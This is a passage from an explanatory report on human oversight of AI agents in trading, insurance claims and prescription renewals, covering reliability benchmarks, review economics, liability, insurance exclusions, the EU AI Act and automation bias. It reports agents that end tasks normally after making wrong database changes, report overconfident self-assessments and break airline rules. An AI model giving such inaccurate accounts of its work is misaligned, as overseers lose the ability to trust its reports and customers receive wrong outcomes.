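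The separate account is the most reliable of these protections. If a customer puts $500 in it and can't borrow, the agent can lose at most $500, whatever it misunderstands. The notification arrives only after the trade, and Robinhood warns that agents' strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". At launch the service covered only shares, but Robinhood planned to add options and cryptocurrencies later. The limits would need to be reviewed for options, because some can lose more than the customer paid.

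In September, Robinhood announced its own agents for millions of users, who can choose between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (Roberts, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, 2026). The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase has let assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade within limits the user sets since June, and the German broker Scalable Capital has also opened its platform to AI assistants, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026).

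Charles Schwab has been more careful. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) describes a small pilot, announced in October, in which traders can connect one AI model to Schwab's systems. Schwab controls the login and doesn't let the model move clients' funds. This restriction is sensible because a customer still has shares to sell after a bad trade but may have nothing left after a transfer to a thief's account.

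The difference between brokers and banks probably depends more on who bears the losses than on how good the agents are. JPMorgan would bear the losses from its own agent's mistakes, while Robinhood earns money from its customers' activity and the customers bear the losses. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have asked the SEC how it views brokers' AI agent services, citing investor protection and brokers' duties (Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*).

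### What trading contests can show

In public contests, language models have traded with real money and nobody approving their orders. The best known is Alpha Arena, run by the research company Nof1. In its first season, from mid-October to early November 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency futures, which are contracts on the future price of coins such as Bitcoin. All six had the same instructions and market data, and could borrow to make larger bets.

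Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. The other four lost money: Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 31%, Grok 4 about 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro about 57% and GPT-5 about 63%.

These results are very weak evidence of which model trades best. If an account trading with borrowed money typically gains or loses 5% in a day purely by chance, its typical swing over 17 days is about 21%. The best of six unrelated accounts run by traders with no skill would then be expected to finish about 26% ahead before fees, more than Qwen gained. Each model also had only one account, over one short period, and all six were betting on the same few coins. Another model could easily have won in a different fortnight, and newer models have since replaced all six.

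In tests before the contest, Nof1 found that several models misread a list of prices. Nof1 had told them that the newest price came first, but they read the list from oldest to newest and mistook falling prices for rising ones. Nof1 fixed this by reversing the list. An agent that made the same error at a bank could buy a stock it should have sold, using an order of normal size, at the market price and within its credit limit.

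## Why rare errors keep people in the loop

An agent that rarely misreads a price list can still make an expensive mistake. Its average success rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a firm can let it work unsupervised. The firm also needs to know whether the agent fails on the same cases every time and how much each failure costs.

### Small errors over many steps

The agent described earlier, which gets each step right 99% of the time, completes ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time. Over 50 steps, the chance falls to 61% (0.99^50).

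This calculation assumes that every step is equally risky, that steps fail independently, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Real jobs violate all three assumptions. An agent that notices and fixes half of its errors would complete 50 steps successfully about 78% of the time. Errors may also cluster in difficult jobs. If the agent makes no errors on half of the jobs and has a 2% risk of error at each step on the other half, the average risk per step is still 1%, but the agent completes 68% of the jobs without a mistake.

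A hospital has to test whole prescription renewals to find out how often an agent will get one wrong, because it can't work that out from the agent's error rate on single steps.

### Success on every attempt

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has agents serve simulated shoppers and airline passengers, then compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one. It proposes a stricter measure than average success, called pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged across tasks. Pass@k, by contrast, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. That is useful to a programmer who can test ten versions of some code and keep the one that works, but an insurer needs to pay each claim correctly the first time.

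An agent with a 90% chance of success on every attempt has only a 43% chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task (0.9^8), a measure called pass^8. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) explains that this calculation works only if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth has both an average success rate and a pass^8 of 90%.

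An insurer would much rather have an agent that always fails on the same tenth of its claims than one that might fail on any claim, because staff can find out which claims the first agent gets wrong and handle those themselves.

Real agents' errors are partly random and partly concentrated on particular tasks. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shopping tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been 2%. METR found a similar mixture when it gave GPT-5 tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

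### How reliable newer models are

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 invented office tasks in online retail, travel booking, car insurance and staff support. Each model tried each task 20 times.

| Model | Average success | Tasks completed all 20 times | Mixed results | Tasks failed all 20 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
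| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 70 | 215 | 222 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but Opus 5 is far more predictable. About 62% of its failures were on tasks it never completed (106 tasks), compared with 26% for GPT-5.4 (45 tasks). GPT-6 Astra has a lower average than GPT-5.4, but there were nearly twice as many tasks that it completed on every attempt.

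Newer models do much better on this test. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, completed 70 tasks on every attempt, and Opus 5 completed 241. But Opus 5 still failed more than half of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts. Car insurance tasks had the lowest average success rate, about 33% across 14 of the models, but Opus 5 succeeded on about 66% of its attempts at them.

The test is harsh in some ways. It counted technical faults, such as a failed connection, against the model, and a single wrong or extra change to the database failed the whole attempt. The simulated customers also sometimes made claims that their scripts didn't support. The differences between models therefore matter more than the exact percentages.

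The failures were also hard to spot. In 67% of the failed attempts by 12 models, the agent had changed a record, ended the conversation normally and received no error message from its last tool. A supervisor who read only the closing message would probably have thought the job was done.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They repeated each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail, and asked the agents how confident they were. Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the research tasks.

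The agents handled tool failures well, but some did worse when a request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The two studies disagree partly because of how Rabanser and colleagues score consistency. An agent scores 1 on a task that it always completes or always fails, and 0 on a task that it completes half the time. An agent that improves from never completing a task to completing it half the time therefore scores lower, although it is more useful. This is a fair way to measure predictability, but it can hide progress. For an insurer, the number of tasks an agent completes every time is probably more informative, and that number has risen a lot.

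Rabanser and colleagues also argue against counting on better models alone to make agents reliable. A model that was right 100% of the time would be reliable, but no current model is close to that on realistic tasks. METR publishes estimates of the length of tasks that agents can complete with 50% and 80% success rates, and it expects the length they can complete with very high reliability to grow at a similar pace. If METR is right, reliable agents are coming, but they will handle shorter tasks than the published figures suggest.

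### When a review is worth its cost

A 2% error rate might be acceptable for one insurance claim but too high for another. Let p be the chance that the agent gets a case wrong, L the loss if it does, d the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and c the cost of a review.

Without a review, the average loss per case is p × L. With one, the insurer pays c and still loses money on the errors the reviewer misses, which cost p × (1 − d) × L on average. The review therefore saves p × d × L, and it pays for itself when

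p × d × L > c

The numbers below are illustrative. They assume that the agent gets 2% of claims wrong, each error costs the full value of the claim, and a review costs $25.

| | $300 claim | $80,000 claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss without review | $6 | $1,600 |
| Saving if the reviewer catches every error | $6 | $1,600 |
| Saving if the reviewer catches half | $3 | $800 |
| Cost of the review | $25 | $25 |

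Reviewing a claim breaks even at $1,250 if the reviewer catches every error and at $2,500 if the reviewer catches half. So reviewing the $300 claim wastes money even with a perfect reviewer, but the $80,000 claim is well worth reviewing even if the reviewer misses half of the errors.

Under this rule, an insurer could stop reviewing claims like the $300 one once the agent's error rate fell below about 8%. For claims like the $80,000 one, the agent would have to make fewer than one error in 3,200 cases. As models improve, they can therefore take over small claims long before large ones.

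The formula leaves out the harm that reviewers do. If the person who catches half of the agent's errors also spoils one correct decision in 100, at the same cost per error, those new mistakes would cost an average of $784 per case on $80,000 claims. Together with the $25 fee, they would exceed the $800 saving. Such harm is plausible, since doctors' edits sometimes made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse. Reviews also delay the 98% of claims that the agent got right.

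The result depends even more on whose losses L includes. A wrongful denial saves the insurer money, so if L covers only the insurer's own losses, the rule never justifies checking a denial. The rule gives a sensible answer only if L includes the customer's loss, which is a good reason for laws like California's to require a person for denials instead of leaving the choice to the insurer.

Medical harm is harder to put into the formula because people disagree about the price of a damaged kidney. Other industries avoid the problem by setting a maximum rate for the worst failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite American aviation, which aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Testing an agent on a few hundred cases could not show that it meets a standard like that.

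### Letting the agent's confidence decide

If an insurer could tell which claims the agent had probably got wrong, it could send only those to a person instead of reviewing every claim of the same size. The usual way to find them is to have the agent or a separate program give each case a confidence score. The agent then handles on its own the cases that score above a chosen threshold, and people take the rest.

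The review rule can set the confidence threshold. If a review costs $25 and the reviewer catches every error, a $300 claim needs review when the chance of error is above 8.3%, meaning a confidence score below about 92%. An $80,000 claim would need review at any score below 99.97%. No agent's confidence scores are reliable at that level, so in practice people would review all of the large claims.

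Suppose the agent gets 50 of 1,000 small claims wrong. It scores 700 of the claims above the threshold and handles those without human review. If the scores are good, only seven of the 700 might be wrong, an error rate of 1%, and the other 43 errors would be among the 300 claims that people review. But if the scores are unrelated to whether the agent is right, about 35 of the 700 will be wrong. The insurer saves the same number of staff hours either way, so it might not notice the difference.

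Random checks of the confident cases can reveal the problem, which an insurer would miss if it reviewed only the low-scoring claims. Staff who check 35 of the 700 confident cases every week should find three or four errors in ten weeks if the scores are good, and 17 or 18 if the scores are useless.

An overconfident agent might give a score of 95% to claims that it gets right only 70% of the time. Under the rule, the insurer would then estimate the average loss on a $300 claim at $15 and skip the review, when the true average is $90. The insurer can correct this by comparing past scores with results and adjusting the threshold.

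Adjusting the threshold won't help if the agent gives every claim the same confidence score. An agent that is 95% confident about everything and right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, meaning its confidence matches its success rate. But its scores don't show which 5% are wrong.

AI agents are often overconfident, and their confidence scores often fail to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. On the airline tasks, which resemble claims work more than the research tasks do, all the agents were overconfident, and most of their scores were no better than chance at identifying correct answers. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. On the research tasks, most models had at least a modest ability to identify their own mistakes, and newer ones were better calibrated. With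 only 26 airline tasks, the results for individual models are uncertain, but they give an insurer little reason to trust an agent's confidence score without testing it.

Agents also struggle with doubtful cases. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether they correctly choose to go ahead with an analysis, divert it or stop. On the tasks that called for diverting, 11 of 13 agents never got every decision right on all three attempts at the same task. GPT-6 Astra was much more consistent on the tasks that called for stopping, handling each one correctly on either all three attempts or none.

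Another approach is to run the agent several times on the same claim and send it to a person if the answers differ. This should work well for a model like GPT-5.4, whose results vary a lot between attempts. It may work less well for Opus 5, because if an agent makes the same mistake every time, its answers will match and the claim won't be sent to a person. Repeated runs also multiply the computing cost, though a few extra may still be much cheaper than a $25 review.

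### How soon an error shows

To apply the rule, an organization has to estimate p, which it can only do if it finds out which cases went wrong. Trading firms usually find out fastest. If an agent buys 10,000 shares instead of 1,000, the extra shares appear in the firm's records within seconds of the trade. Somebody still has to react, and losses can grow quickly in the meantime, as when Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes. A badly chosen investment is harder to recognize than a wrong quantity because it can look like bad luck for months.

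A wrong insurance payment may stay hidden until an audit, because customers rarely complain about an overpayment and may not notice an underpayment. Even when a health insurer refuses to pay for treatment, most patients don't appeal.

A pharmacist may question a wrong dose the same day, but a drug that slowly damages the kidneys may not cause symptoms for months. If the agent failed to order a blood test, the doctor may have no result that shows the damage. The patient might have become ill anyway, so the doctor may never connect the illness with the missing test.

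Errors also accumulate until someone notices them. If an agent handles 500 cases a day and a software update causes it to get 2% of them wrong, a firm that notices the same evening has ten cases to correct, while one that relies on an audit every 90 days could have 900.

In hospitals and insurance, human review therefore also provides an estimate of the error rate before the real outcomes are known. A clinic that stops reviewing renewals because the agent seems safe loses its quickest way of noticing that the agent has become less safe. The estimate is imperfect, since reviewers can be wrong too, but it arrives in hours instead of months. Spot checks would preserve most of this benefit.

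### People make mistakes too

People also make errors, so it would be unfair to demand perfection from agents. A human trader at Citigroup mistakenly created a $444 billion basket of shares. In the g-AMIE study, both groups of clinicians invented or misremembered details more often than the agent did, although the clinicians were working in an unfamiliar way.

If staff get 3% of claims wrong and an agent gets 2% wrong, letting the agent do the work prevents a third of the errors. Someone may still need to check the agent, just as a bank may require two signatures on a large transfer even if both employees are excellent.

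An agent's errors can also be worse than a person's even if they are equally frequent. Rabanser and colleagues describe two imaginary file-management agents that each succeed 80% of the time. One occasionally puts a document in the wrong folder, while the other occasionally deletes documents for good, which makes it less safe. Similarly, a claims agent that makes as many mistakes as the staff is less safe than they are if it sometimes pays $30,000 instead of $300, a mistake an experienced employee would probably notice.

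The biggest difference between an agent's errors and those of staff is that an agent can repeat the same error on every case. Suppose an insurer pays 10,000 claims of $300 a month. If its staff make unrelated errors on 2% of them, it loses about $60,000 every month, a steady loss it can budget for. An agent might instead make no errors in most months but, one month in 50, have a fault that makes it get every claim wrong. The average loss is still $60,000 a month, but it comes as $3 million at once, about every four years, which a small insurer might not survive.

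Yet a fault that affects every claim is the easiest to catch. A person checking ten files each morning would find it on the first day, and a cap on total daily payments would limit the damage until then. Both measures would cost less than reviewing all 10,000 claims to prevent it.

A mistake that affects only one type of case is more troublesome. Ritchie and colleagues saw several models make such a mistake in their simulated computer shop. A customer asked about graphics cards made by "Vortex Labs", but the shop's database spelled the brand as one word. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max searched for the two-word name, found nothing, and told the customer that the shop didn't sell those cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as a possible error and searched another way. These are old models, but an agent that behaved like the first three would probably give the same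 wrong answer to everyone who asked about the brand, and switching to another company's model might not help.

An insurer's agent could misread a clause in an old policy the same way every time. If 2% of customers have that policy, the overall error rate is only 2%, but every one of those customers receives the wrong payment. A reviewer who checks 100 random files would see about two errors and might dismiss them as unrelated slips. If a hundred claims handlers did the work instead, some would read the clause correctly, and the disagreement might lead someone to ask which reading was right.

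Repeated errors are, however, easier to correct. Once the insurer discovers the misreading, it can search for every customer with that policy, correct all the payments and test the fix on the same claims. Two hundred unrelated mistakes by a hundred different people would be much harder to trace.

The advantage comes only after someone discovers the error, so repeated errors are most dangerous where they take longest to appear. If an agent left out the same kidney test every time it renewed a common drug, patients at every clinic using the agent could miss the test for months before anyone saw a link between those who fell ill.

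## Who answers for an agent's mistake

If an agent overlooks a missing kidney test and a patient falls ill, the patient can't sue the agent. AI systems aren't legal persons, so they can't owe damages or lose a licence. Joanna Smykowski, a New York attorney, told Live Science she doubts that a company can avoid responsibility by saying its AI acted on its own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from the airline and ordered it to pay a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

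### What a firm can and can't hand over

Under the Market Access Rule, a broker can let software check and block orders, but the broker must keep control of that software and its chief executive must certify it. In Britain, a firm and its senior managers answer for an agent even if a supplier built it. After the Citigroup trader's typing error, regulators fined the bank for its weak controls. These rules mainly protect the market, and Robinhood's customers still bear any losses their agents make.

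An insurer can let software approve claims, but a California health insurer breaks the law if it lets software refuse treatment as medically unnecessary, even when the refusal is correct. No comparable rule covers claims for spoiled food, but the insurer still owes what the policy promises, whether a person or software made the mistake. An insurer can also restrict itself through the wording of its insurance documents, as UnitedHealth may have done in those at issue in the nH Predict lawsuit.

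In medicine, an agent can collect the records and draft the prescription, but state laws generally assume that only a licensed human can prescribe, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*. Utah had to waive some of its rules before an AI system could renew prescriptions. The website AI Standard of Care reports that in 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards suggested holding clinicians, not AI makers, liable for the technology's errors.

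### One wrong renewal

Suppose a clinic's agent drafts a renewal of a 70-year-old patient's blood-pressure prescription. The drug can harm the kidneys, so the clinic requires a blood test every year, but the patient's last one was 20 months ago. The agent's summary doesn't mention that the test is overdue. A doctor signs it within seconds, and six months later a hospital finds serious kidney damage.

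The patient would probably start with the doctor, since the person who signs a prescription is normally responsible for any problems it causes, as Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) explains. To win a malpractice claim, the patient must show that the doctor took less care than a competent doctor would have, and that this caused the injury. In Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI's Role in Medicine* (2024), the health law professor Michelle Mello and the computer scientist Neel Guha say that patients in such cases argue that the doctor should have caught the software's error or reached the right conclusion independently.

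That argument is strong here because the date of the last test was in the record. It is harder to prove that the signature caused the damage, because the doctor could reply that the kidneys were already failing. Without a recent blood test, neither side can easily prove whether they were.

*The new malpractice frontier* (Medical Economics, 2025) suggests that the standard of competent care may come to include AI. A doctor could then also face a claim for ignoring an agent's correct warning about an overdue test.

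The patient could also sue the clinic for negligence. The clinic chose the agent, decided how to test it and set how many renewals each doctor had to handle. The patient's case would be stronger if the clinic never tried the agent on patients with overdue tests. If the clinic also never told patients that it used AI, the patient could add a claim for lack of informed consent, a risk that Stanford's AI institute, HAI, raises for hospitals.

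In a product liability claim against the developer, the patient could argue that the design was defective because a fixed rule could have blocked any renewal without a recent kidney result, or that the developer knew the agent sometimes missed overdue tests and failed to warn the clinic. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* points out that warnings are difficult to write for software with probabilistic output. The developer could easily add a notice telling doctors to check everything, but it would give them almost no useful information. The developer would argue that the doctor had the full record and signed anyway.

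Nobody can say with much confidence how a court would divide the blame. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases for *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries. Those decisions covered ordinary software as well as AI, and some had nothing to do with health care. Hogan Lovells finds no clear framework for claims against AI developers.

After paying the patient, the clinic may try to recover the money from the company that sold the agent. Their contract determines how they split the cost, but it doesn't normally limit what the patient can claim. Suppose the clinic settles for $600,000, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees of $60,000. The clinic and its insurer would pay the remaining $540,000. With an uncapped indemnity (a promise to cover the other side's losses), the vendor could owe the full $600,000.

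ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* therefore advises health care providers to get an indemnity that specifically covers plausible but wrong output. The agent's summary would fit that description if it implied the patient's tests were up to date. Stanford HAI also suggests that hospitals use their contracts to override disclaimers that shift liability from the developer to the user.

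### When no doctor signs

In Utah, a company called Doctronic runs a pilot in which an AI agent renews prescriptions. In April 2026 a physician still approved every renewal before it went to a pharmacy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In the later phases, doctors would review renewals only afterwards, so a patient harmed by a mistaken renewal would lose the most obvious person to sue, the doctor who approved it.

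Utah has waived some licensing rules, but its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) still lets injured patients seek any legal remedy from the company. It makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system and requires it to cover claims against the two state agencies that signed.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk", but Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that the company's terms of service disclaim liability for the system. A court might refuse to enforce that disclaimer against an injured patient. Mello told Marketplace that courts haven't decided whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them.

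Digital Diagnostics has taken a clearer position. It makes software that checks for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the result, and AI Standard of Care reports that the company accepts liability by contract. That seems the fairest arrangement when no clinician reviews the decision, because the developer is best able to find and fix the error.

### What liability insurers will cover

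Doctronic has a malpractice policy that covers the AI itself, according to Fortune (2026). The policy makes it more likely that an injured patient would receive any money a court awarded, but it doesn't determine who is at fault. Sheppard Mullin expects the policy may also influence how courts and regulators assign responsibility in later cases.

Doctors who use AI may already have malpractice cover for it. In October 2025, a representative of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics (2025) that the company's policies had no AI exclusion and that it would still defend a doctor if AI played a part in a claim. Other insurers were adding AI clauses, some of which distinguished tools approved by the Food and Drug Administration from experimental ones. A hospital whose policy has such a clause has a financial reason to choose an approved tool, even if a newer one performs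 better.

General business insurance is moving in the opposite direction. In July 2025, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy language for American insurers, published a set of forms excluding generative AI. Insurers began filing them with state regulators a month later, and the forms carry a January 2026 edition date. The three main versions are:

| Form | What it removes when the harm arises from generative AI |
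| --- | --- |
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, under general liability |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. An agent built on a language model fits this definition.

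By July 31, 2026, insurers had made 4,078 filings of generative AI exclusions across 49 states and Washington, DC, and 2,369 of them were in force. The figures come from an insurance marketplace's review, which Rosanes describes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. They show that insurers may use the exclusions, but not how many customers' policies include one. A vice president at ISO's parent company, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal (2026) in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

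The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for other kinds of policy, including errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. The exclusion removes cover for claims over almost any use or development of AI. Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk* says that professional liability policies have no AI exclusions. Berkley's form and the errors and omissions policies in the state filings show that this is not always true, but it may still be true of most doctors' malpractice cover.

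In the renewal example, the exclusions would therefore probably matter more to the vendor than to the doctor. A damaged kidney is a bodily injury, which CG 35 08 excludes from the vendor's product cover. If the vendor has no other insurance and little money, its indemnity to the clinic may be worth very little. Insure Your Agent's *Does My Business Insurance Cover AI Errors* describes a specialist policy that has offered up to $25 million per organization since January 2026. A clinic could ask for proof of such a policy before signing.

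Insurance also gives a clinic a reason to keep requiring a doctor's signature. An ordinary malpractice policy may pay for a mistake if a doctor approves each renewal. Without that approval, the clinic may have to rely on policies that exclude AI or were never written for an agent acting alone.

It is still uncertain how far the exclusions reach, and no leading case had tested them by July 2026. Their wording requires only that a claim "arise out of" generative AI, so an insurer could invoke one even if the agent did only a small part of the work. But courts read exclusions narrowly, and Bloomberg Government's *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* argues that courts won't enforce one that defeats the purpose of the policy. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal, expects the exclusions to spread quickly but thinks some insurers will cover AI for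 an extra premium.

### What the EU will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it and interpret its output. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The supplier must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

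Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it doesn't require a person to approve every decision. It sets a fixed approval rule only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A hospital could therefore comply with spot checks and a stop button for some tasks, if the risk were low enough.

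The Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

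The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain which uses of AI count as high risk. The Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*.

| Use | High-risk? |
| --- | --- |
| Assessing risk or setting prices for life and health insurance | Yes |
| Handling claims at a private health insurer | No |
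| Car and home insurance | No |
| Assessing who qualifies for public healthcare benefits | Yes, even if an official decides |
| Summarizing medical reports for that official | Exempt, if the official must review the relevant information |
| Prioritizing emergency calls and emergency patients | Yes |
| Deciding whether to lend to investors against their shares | No |

Annex III doesn't list share trading, so the financial rules would govern a trading agent. A prescription agent's status depends on whether it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. It probably would if it recommends treatment, but probably not if it only books appointments.

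Oddly, the EU's draft treats an AI system that sets a customer's health insurance premium as high-risk, but not one that helps decide whether to pay for the customer's operation. The Commission reasons that checking a claim against a policy is different from assessing a person's risk, though it accepts that the result may affect how useful the insurance is. It is much stricter about public benefits, where it counts even software that only flags applications for investigation, because a flag can lead to delay or refusal. A private insurer's flag can have the same effect. American states such as California have concentrated on claim denials, which the EU's draft leaves out.

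*Is my use case a high risk AI system* (Data Protection Report, 2026) quotes the draft guidelines, under which a requirement for human involvement isn't enough to make a system "low risk", so a supplier can't avoid the high-risk rules just by adding a person.

### Does a signature only move the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish compares this to an operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, and so protects the system and the companies behind it.

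The doctor in the renewal example fits this description quite well. Suppose the clinic gives her 60 renewals a day and half an hour to sign them. Reading each record properly takes three minutes, so reading them all would take three hours. She didn't choose the agent or write its summary, and she can't change her schedule. Yet the malpractice claim names her first, and the developer's best defense is that she signed the renewal.

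The reply is that a named person has both a reason and the power to refuse. A doctor who could lose her licence has more reason to question a doubtful renewal than a company that treats an occasional settlement as a business expense. She can refuse to sign the prescription, and if enough doctors do that, the clinic has to give them more time or improve the agent. Without her signature, the patient would also have no particular person to question. The signature doesn't rule out claims against the clinic and the developer.

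The reply is convincing only where refusing is practical. The doctor needs enough time to read the record, and the clinic must not punish her for sending renewals back. UnitedHealth's care coordinators were formally allowed to disagree with the software, but they reportedly risked discipline for missing their targets, which gave them a strong reason to go along with it.

Responsibility should therefore depend more on who controls the conditions of a check than on who signs it off. If the clinic allows 30 seconds for a three-minute check, it should bear most of the liability when the check fails, and the patient can argue this in a negligence claim. Financial regulators already do something like this, as the fine on Citigroup showed. The EU's oversight rule is weaker on this point. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes it for concentrating on the companies that supply AI, which leaves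 the working conditions that encourage over-reliance largely unaddressed. A supplier can warn the doctor about automation bias, but only the clinic can give her enough time to do the checks properly.

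## When human review fails to catch errors

Even a reviewer who is free to refuse will miss errors if there are too many cases and very few contain mistakes. Suppose an insurer's agent prepares 1,000 claims a day and one employee approves them. At 30 seconds each, the work takes eight hours and 20 minutes without a break. If the agent gets 1% of the claims wrong, the employee comes across an error about once every 50 minutes.

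At first the employee may open every file. After hundreds of files without errors, reading only the agent's summary starts to seem enough. Usually this does no harm, because each claim has a 99% chance of being correct. When it does cause harm, the employee may not find out for months, if ever, so nothing prompts them to check more carefully again.

But the agent wrote that summary, so if it misread a clause in the policy, the summary will probably repeat the mistake and the payment will look right to the reviewer.

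Disagreeing also takes more effort than agreeing. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes a doctor who performs a thyroid ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, which an AI tool flags as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to needless treatment, but to overrule it, the doctor must document and justify the decision, reassure the patient, and take the risk that the tool was right. The claims employee faces a milder version of this, since approving takes one click and rejecting means writing an explanation while the queue grows.

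If an AI agent is right 99% of the time, an employee who ends up approving everything will be too, and will finish early. A manager who looks only at speed and accuracy might consider them the best reviewer on the team. Automation bias can therefore set in without anyone being lazy. Warnings don't necessarily prevent it, as when the Citigroup trader dismissed 711 of them.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

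A notorious case of hasty review involved software much simpler than an agent. The American health insurer Cigna keeps a list, known as PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), of the tests and procedures it accepts for particular diagnoses. When a claim doesn't match the list, the system sends it to a Cigna doctor to sign the denial.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit." The denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total, but would have taken about 15,000 hours at three minutes a claim. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the two months.

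Former Cigna executives said that the usual process for denying a claim, in which a nurse and then a doctor reviewed it, could cost a few hundred dollars, so the company had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without question. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. A full review would probably have cost more than that, so the denials would save money only if they received little or no review.

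One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, who is a doctor, appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he needed the test to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

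Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests. It also points out that the review takes place after treatment, so a denial can leave a patient with a bill but can't stop the care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit brought by patients, Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It says its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, but it doesn't list the patient's medical record among these.

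No court has decided how carefully the doctors worked. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the patients' claim for the benefits themselves and dropped three patients from the case because Cigna showed that PxDx hadn't denied their claims. He let others continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to members and broken California's law on unfair competition. The plan promised that a medical director would make the decision, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors controlled the system. According to *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the judge rejected a reading that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The ruling was based on the plan's wording, so it doesn't mean that every insurer must have a doctor read every file.

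By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on October 30 the patients asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people. Under the dates proposed in August, the two sides will argue about that request until at least March 2027.

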